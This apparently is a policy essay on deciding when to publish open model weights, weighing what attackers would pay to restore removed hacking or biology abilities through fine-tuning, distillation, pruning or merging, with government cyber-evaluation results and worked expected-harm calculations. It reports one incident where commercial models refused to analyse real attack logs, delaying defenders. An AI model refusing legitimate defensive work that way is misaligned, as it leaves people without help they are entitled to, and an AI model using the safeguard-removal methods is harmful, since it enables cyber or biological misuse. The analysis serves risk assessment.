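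Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has a close substitute in the earlier Kimi K3. When Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more post-training (the training that follows the initial run on general text), as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, and K3's weights had been public since July. An attacker could train K3 in hacking instead. The safeguard therefore can't raise an attacker's cost above the cost of training K3, which would probably be far cheaper than building a model of this size from scratch.

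The ceiling can also be well below what the developer paid for training. An attacker who wants help with viruses doesn't need a model that writes poetry or works in 50 languages, so a smaller specialised model might be enough. The attacker can also use methods that others have published instead of paying for the research behind them.

Attackers can also save money through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but this may not copy every ability they want. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than the leading American models. If so, a cheaply distilled model could be good at general tasks and still lack the dangerous skill an attacker wants.

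The ceiling also falls over time as training gets cheaper. Chan and colleagues considered the objection that attackers will soon be able to train their own models, making fine-tuning irrelevant. They replied that if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and that cost halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. The halving rate comes from computer vision research and may not hold for language models.

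Their reply works for hobbyists, but richer attackers would have a much shorter wait. At the same rate, costs fall by a factor of 16 in three years. The computing needed to train gpt-oss-120b would then fall from about $5.25 million, at the price used earlier, to about $330,000, and Inkling's would fall from $23 million to $1.4 million. A group with $1 million could pay for the first but not the second. If costs instead fell fourfold each year, Inkling's training run would cost about $360,000 after three years. These sums leave out staff and failed experiments, so an inexperienced group would pay more. Still, a safeguard on a model of this size might protect against a well-funded criminal group for only a few years, however hard it is to remove.

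### Whether to leave states out

The substitution ceiling is the basis of an argument that a release test should ignore state attackers. Rosati made a version of it when setting aside groups that can train their own models. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A state that wants the capability can train a model that has it.
2. The state can do this quickly and discreetly enough for its purposes.
3. Publishing the weights therefore adds little to what the state can do.
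4. A release decision should count only the harm that the release adds.
5. So the attacker budget should not be a state's budget.

The first premise is reasonable for the United States and China, whose companies already build leading models, but doubtful for poorer states. A government might have $10 million for one operation, which is RAND's ceiling for a leading state-sponsored group, but no team that has trained a large model. It could hire a few engineers to alter Inkling, whereas training a similar model would take $23 million in computing and much more experience. Even a state that can find the money, as North Korea has by stealing cryptocurrency, may be short of chips and engineers. Published weights could make a large difference to such a state.

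Speed is a problem for the second premise, even for rich states. Moonshot AI released K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October, so it substantially improved an existing model in about three months. A state that starts from published weights also avoids having to prepare for and run the initial training. Saving a few months may not matter to a weapons program expected to take ten years, but it could matter a great deal in a war.

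A state that wants secrecy also has reason to alter an existing model instead of training its own. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, and foreign intelligence services may notice them. By the earlier estimates, $1 million of computing is 4.4% of what Inkling's training used, so a state could do the work on a small cluster over several months. Using a published model also makes an attack easier to deny, because thousands of other people have the same file. Chan and colleagues think AI-assisted attacks would be difficult to attribute in any case.

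The fourth premise is sound as long as the developer applies it to each state separately. A developer can't infer from China's ability to train its own model what a release would add for a country without that ability. The argument is therefore a good reason to ignore a $1 billion program run by a leading AI power, but a much weaker reason to ignore a $10 million operation by a state without an AI industry, and most states are closer to the second case.

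A state's budget could also matter because the state might restore a capability in a model, then give the model to an allied militia or put it online. A leading AI power could instead share a model it had trained itself, but a poorer state would need someone else's weights.

### Comparing models instead of choosing a budget

If substitute models limit what a safeguard can achieve, a developer might ask only whether its model is more dangerous than those already available, without choosing an attacker budget. Thinking Machines and DeepSeek both rely mainly on this comparison.

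But a full comparison still involves a budget:

Δ(b) = A_new(b) − A_old(b)

Let A_new(b) be the highest level of dangerous capability an attacker can reach by spending b on the new model, A_old(b) the highest level they can reach by spending b on existing models, and Δ(b) = A_new(b) − A_old(b). If Δ(b) is zero or less at every budget, the developer doesn't need to choose a budget. In the earlier example of two models that differed only after expensive training, Δ(b) was zero after refusal removal and 15 points at $250,000.

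Comparing models only by ability can also hide a fall in price. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A model that adds no new ability can therefore let an attacker make about 45 times as many attempts for the same money. Thinking Machines recognises part of this problem when it calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient".

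### Kimi K3 and the choice of baseline

The choice of comparison models can decide the result, as the government tests of Kimi K3 show. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted model before Moonshot AI published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

In the first, models had to write attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. But K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

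The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven.

One success in ten runs is weak evidence about the true success rate, which could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and triggering an alert had no consequences. Still, an attacker who downloads the model can keep trying. If each run cost $50, ten would cost $500, which is within a hobbyist's budget.

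K3 looks like a minor addition to the risk when compared with the best closed models, but it is a clear advance over GLM-5.2. The comparison with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, is fairer for most attackers because the institutes tested the closed models with their service-level safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes don't report fine-tuning K3, so its results may understate what an attacker could do with it.

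### Small steps that raise the baseline

The network test illustrates how quickly the small improvements that Wallace and colleagues warned about could add up. Suppose developers agreed that a new open model may reach up to six steps further than the best existing one. K3 would pass, because it reached step 17 and the best earlier open model reached step 11. The next model could reach step 23 and the one after that step 29, which is further than the best American models got in the July tests, and both would still satisfy the rule.

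Open models have advanced quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot AI had said it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, so either the reduction was modest or the model would otherwise have done better.

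In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. By December, it thought the gap had broadly held, while open models had become more capable. A rule based only on the gap would therefore show little change, even though open models had become much better at hacking. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, which is useful only if they can fix their systems that quickly.

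A developer could avoid the drift by fixing its baseline at a certain date, but the baseline would eventually become unrealistic. A developer that chose GLM-5.2 in June and never updated it might still be holding back a model as capable as K3, even though attackers can download K3. Holding the model back would deprive defenders of a useful tool while barely hindering attackers. The developer could instead limit both the size of each step and the total rise since a fixed date, but it would then have to decide how much total rise is too much, which is the same judgment as setting the dangerous level K.

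## Whether any budget gives a defensible release line

A developer that has estimated the restoration cost, allowing for copies and substitutes, still needs a rule for turning the estimate into a decision. Five candidate rules are based on a fixed sum, a share of the original training cost, a named attacker, a requirement that release add no risk beyond substitute models, and expected harm summed over classes of attacker.

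### Fixed sums and shares of training cost

The simplest rule is to publish the weights if restoration costs more than a fixed sum, such as the forum commenter's $1 million. The developer only has to estimate that cost, and outsiders know the threshold in advance.

The main objection is that any budget is arbitrary. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes this complaint about laws that exempt models below a cost or compute limit, because developers just above the limit suddenly face liability they can't predict. A release rule with a $1 million budget would have a similar problem. A model that costs $1.1 million to restore would pass and one that costs $900,000 would fail, although testers can't measure the cost nearly that precisely. The same budget would also apply whether the harm was spam or a pandemic. However, any threshold would separate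 some nearly identical models, and outsiders can hold a developer to a stated budget more easily than to an unstated judgment.

Setting the budget as a share of training cost, such as the commenter's 1% to 10%, also requires the developer to know that cost. The rule reflects the ceiling set by the cost of building an equal model, but it lets cheap models through with very little protection. At 1%, a model that cost $5 million to train would pass if restoration cost just over $50,000, which a well-established criminal group could afford. A supporter could fairly reply that cheap general-purpose models are usually weak and that attackers could train their own, but a small model that specialises in biology could be both cheap and dangerous.

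### A named attacker

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker before they test a model, using six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer that had already described its attacker couldn't switch to a weaker one after seeing the results. Medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial for a similar reason.

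Few developers come close to this. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve, and one of the most detailed descriptions of an attacker came from the AI company Magic. In 2024 Magic imagined a malicious attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate.

A developer using this rule needs evidence about real attackers, and there is some evidence about how much money they spend. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin program cost about $69 million, far more than the $10 million a popular account gives for its factory.

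Past plots show only what people spent on the weapons available to them, such as homemade bombs. A group might spend much more if the money could buy expert help with a pathogen. The most dangerous attacker may also be one that nobody thought to name. A developer can partly meet this objection by publishing descriptions of several attackers, so that critics can point out who is missing.

### No added risk over substitutes

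According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was high-level consensus by January 2025 that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. To apply this rule, a developer needs to know how dangerous its own model and the alternatives could become if attackers worked on them.

Critics worry that if every developer reasons this way, small steps could gradually add up. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* also warns that one careless release could lead many companies to weaken their safeguards at once, and notes that companies find it hard to measure a competitor's model accurately. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with earlier open releases, calling them a slippery slope.

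The blog post *marginal risk is bs* also makes a moral objection: a laboratory with poor security isn't excused because another laboratory is just as careless. A commenter on the post gives an example in which the marginal risk looks small even though the total risk is very high. Suppose each AI developer has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and a third raises it by less than three percentage points.

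Still, withholding a model doesn't take other developers' models out of circulation, and GovAI accepts that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible. The best version of the marginal-risk rule adds an absolute limit, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing, using an internal framework and no external oversight. Publishing the absolute limit would make it more reassuring to outsiders.

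### Expected harm

The remaining rule is to add up the harm that each class of attacker would probably cause and compare it with the benefits of release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting misuse limits by expected harm. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. It multiplies the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for a public hosted service and can be higher for open weights.

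With restoration cost included, the rule is to publish the weights if

Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × Fᵢ(C) × sᵢ × hᵢ < V

The sum (Σ) covers every class of attacker, and for each class i:

- nᵢ is the number of actors;
- pᵢ is the chance that one of them intends the harm in a given year;
- Fᵢ(C) is the chance that an actor with that intent has a budget of at least C, the restoration cost;
- sᵢ is how much the restored model raises the actor's chance of success;
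- hᵢ is the harm if the actor succeeds.

V is the yearly benefit of releasing the weights.

The other rules leave out parts of this calculation. A developer that names a single attacker considers only that attacker's class, and a developer that uses a fixed sum considers only whether C is above a certain point. If attackers could do just as well with a substitute model, s is zero.

Nobody has most of these numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI, relying heavily on past incidents and expert feedback, and then estimates how much AI adds. This works best for harms with a long record. Anterola and colleagues start by estimating that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs, such as success rates and the factor for open weights, as illustrative.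 They conclude that there is too little evidence to set a numerical limit for biology.

Supporters can reply that a developer using any other rule makes the same assumptions without writing them down. Writing them down also shows which ones affect the decision.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has withheld a model's hacking and biology abilities and values the release at $100 million a year. Every figure in this example is invented.

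| Harm and attacker | Number | Intent | Can pay $5,000 | Can pay $500,000 | Added chance of success | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: lone actors | 100,000 | 1% | 20% | 0% | 10% | $2 million |
| Hacking: criminal or terrorist groups | 500 | 20% | 90% | 5% | 20% | $5 million |
| Hacking: state programs | 20 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 5% | $20 million |
| Biology: lone actors | 100,000 | 0.001% | 20% | 0% | 0.01% | $20 billion |
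| Biology: criminal or terrorist groups | 500 | 0.2% | 100% | 95% | 1% | $20 billion |
| Biology: state programs | 20 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | $20 billion |

Nearly all the groups that want a biological weapon can pay $500,000, because a group that seriously attempts one is likely to be unusually rich. States have their own experts, so they gain less from the restored model than these groups do.

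For lone hackers and a restoration cost of $5,000, the calculation is 100,000 × 1% × 20% × 10% × $2 million = $40 million a year. The next table gives all the results in millions of dollars a year.

| Attacker | Hacking, C = $5,000 | Hacking, C = $500,000 | Biology, C = $5,000 | Biology, C = $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors | 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Criminal or terrorist groups | 90 | 5 | 200 | 190 |
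| State programs | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 140 | 15 | 220 | 210 |

Raising the restoration cost from $5,000 to $500,000 reduces the expected harm from hacking from $140 million, which exceeds the benefit of release, to $15 million, which is well below it. The expected harm from biology falls by only about 5% and remains more than twice the benefit, so the developer should still keep the weights private even if both abilities cost $500,000 to restore. To bring the total expected harm below $100 million, the developer would have to make restoring the biology ability too expensive for more than two-thirds of the groups that want it.

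The biology result depends much more on intent. If 0.02% of groups, rather than 0.2%, wanted a biological weapon, the expected harm would be about $40 million at either restoration cost, and biology alone would no longer rule out a release. There are very few historical cases from which to estimate that percentage, so a developer could measure restoration cost perfectly and still not know whether to release the model.

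### What a failed attack proves

Developers can't measure the restoration cost, C, perfectly, and any error is an overestimate. A successful attack shows that C is no higher than what that attack cost, but failed attacks don't establish a minimum. If a hundred attacks fail at a budget of $250,000, C could still be $5,000, because an attack the developer didn't try might work.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Montreal research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang quotes him and gives an example from the same month. After extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

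Repeated failures provide some evidence. Suppose ten equally capable teams work independently, each spends the whole attacker budget, and all fail. At 95% confidence, the chance that another such team would succeed could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 teams with no successes, which no developer could afford if the budget were large.

Even 1% may be too high for an open-weight model, because so many people can try. If 100 teams each have an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. A team that succeeds can then publish its model for everyone else.

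### How large a margin

Testers can allow for missed attacks by spending more money than the assumed attacker has. The gap Casper and colleagues found between defenders' claims and outside teams' results gives a rough idea of how much more. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that defenders overestimated the strength of their safeguards by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

To claim that a model resists a $10,000 attacker, a developer would then have to spend $100,000 to $1 million on attacks that fail, and for a $1 million attacker, $10 million to $100 million. By the earlier estimate, the computing for Inkling's original training would cost $23 million, so a margin of this size is practical only when the assumed attacker has a fairly small budget.

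Extra money also helps less if testers spend it all on one kind of attack. Casper and colleagues list several methods that researchers have yet to try properly against tamper-resistant models, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging the model with another, and distillation. A developer would probably learn more from several teams using different methods than from one team with ten times the money. If three teams found attacks costing $300,000, $280,000 and $260,000, the estimate would look fairly stable, but if the costs were $300,000, $40,000 and $5,000, a fourth team might well find a cheaper one.

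A developer can also leave a margin in capability by requiring the best attack to stay well below K. DeepSeek promises to document this sort of margin. It protects against attacks slightly better than those the testers tried, but not against an unexpected method that fully restores the ability.

### Costs that fall after release

A margin that is large enough on release day may be too small a few years later. The realistic $1 million attack in the earlier example included $300,000 for engineers, $400,000 for expert-written exercises and $300,000 for computing. If the cost of computing halves every nine months, as Chan and colleagues assumed, the computing bill falls to about $19,000 after three years, but the whole attack still costs about $719,000.

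The other costs could fall much more suddenly. If somebody publishes a suitable set of exercises, the total drops to about $319,000. If AI systems can also do the engineers' work, the attacker pays little beyond the $19,000 for computing and the cost of running those systems. A developer that allows only for cheaper GPUs will therefore underestimate how quickly the budget goes out of date.

No margin can last forever, but a safeguard on published weights doesn't have to. It stops mattering once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, or once defenders have protected themselves against it. The developer can estimate how long that will take and multiply three numbers:

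required cost today = attacker budget × margin for missed attacks × expected fall in cost over the period

Suppose the attacker has $10,000, RAND's budget for an individual professional hacker. If the developer uses a tenfold margin for missed attacks and expects restoration costs to fall 16-fold over three years, the measured restoration cost would have to be at least $1.6 million. O'Brien and colleagues thought that collecting the data to attack their filtered model might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Their filter is among the strongest safeguards researchers have tested, but it would fall far short of $1.6 million.

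This calculation may be too strict, because not every cost will fall 16-fold. But overestimating the fall is easier to correct than underestimating it, because a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, suggests that developers say in advance what would make them reopen a decision, such as the release of new foreign weights or a large fall in the cost of running models. Once a model is public, a review can only warn defenders and influence later releases.

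### What openness is worth

The benefits of release, V, are about as hard to estimate as the harms. Advocates of openness emphasise defence, research and the distribution of power.

An incident in July 2026 supports the argument from defence. After an autonomous agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. As Commey recounts, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. These refusals, meant to stop attackers, delayed the company's response. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private.

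Nvidia's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that altered models are hard to trace or reverse, but argues more generally that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, since open models create demand for its chips. The Hugging Face incident is only one case, and Commey notes that a vetted private copy could serve emergency responders without a public release.

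Thinking Machines points out that researchers needed direct access to open weights to learn how shallow refusals are. That knowledge helps attackers remove refusals, but without it developers might still be relying on them.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers concentration of power the clearest argument for open models (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). AI Frontiers warns that without open models, people would have to rent an essential technology from a handful of companies. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only where confident evidence shows an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, shares the worry about power but takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and rejects unconditional openness. The benefit of avoiding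 concentrated power is hard to value in dollars, so two reasonable people could agree on every expected harm and still disagree about whether to publish a model.

### Irreversibility and rare catastrophes

Advocates of restraint instead put the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open their models only in proportion to demonstrated safety, because there is "no undo button". It also warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence that open models are safe.

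Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* gives a more reassuring view based on past experience. It notes that people called open-weight models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that the alarm passed both times.

This record is good evidence against frequent disasters but weak evidence against rare ones. If open models carried a 1% chance each year of a $20 billion catastrophe, there would be a 95% chance of five years without one, but the expected harm would still be $200 million a year. In addition, the GPT-2 and GPT-4 alarms were about much weaker models than those available now.

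Neither side can easily get the evidence it wants. Failed attacks can't fully demonstrate safety, so a strict reading of Özcan and colleagues' standard could block every powerful release. AI Frontiers would require strong evidence of a rare catastrophe before a restriction, but that evidence might arrive only after the catastrophe. Because a release can't be undone, there is a stronger case for waiting when a delay does little harm and is likely to produce better evidence, but defenders lose the use of the model in the meantime.

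### Releasing in stages

Commey modelled this trade-off by comparing four policies: keeping a model hosted, giving it to selected defenders before everyone else, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, giving defenders early access in 31.3%, keeping the model hosted in 18.3%, and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These figures depend heavily on the range of assumptions and aren't probabilities, but no policy was best under all of them. Publishing with safeguards did well partly because even safeguards that skilled attackers can remove still deter casual misuse.

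An early start is useful only if the defenders finish their work in time. Commey gives the probability that they do so before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

probability = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which well-resourced attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the early period in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95). A one-year head start then works about 70% of the time. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it opened hosted access. A head start that short would work about 7% of the time. If defenders instead took two years on average and attackers three months, even an unlimited head start would work only one time in nine.

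Thinking Machines proposes a staged release in which defenders would use the waiting period to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers would work directly with the weights.

If customers of a monitored fine-tuning service spend $20,000 and get close to a dangerous ability, the developer learns that the ability is cheap to restore while the weights can still be kept private. If nobody gets close, the developer learns less, because serious attackers may be waiting for the weights. A staged release only postpones the choice of budget, because before releasing the weights the developer still has to judge what an attacker could do with the complete file and no supervision.

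### A separate budget for each harm

A developer could also set a different budget for each harm. For hacking, it could use crime statistics and market prices to estimate how the number of capable attackers falls as the restoration cost rises. For biology, where there is too little evidence for such an estimate, it could test against what a group with Aum Shinrikyo's money and patience might spend.

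The model would have to pass every test, which could make the combined rule stricter than critics of precaution would like. The rule would also give a developer more numbers to choose in its own favour. But outsiders could challenge the biology budget without reopening the debate over the hacking budget, and new evidence about one harm would require only one new test.

Even with separate budgets, a developer would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against limits set in advance, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), while many AI organisations rely on marginal risk and have no shared baseline for measuring it. Two developers could therefore agree that a group like Aum might spend $10 million on a biology model, and agree on the group's chance of success, but still disagree about whether to release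 the same weights.
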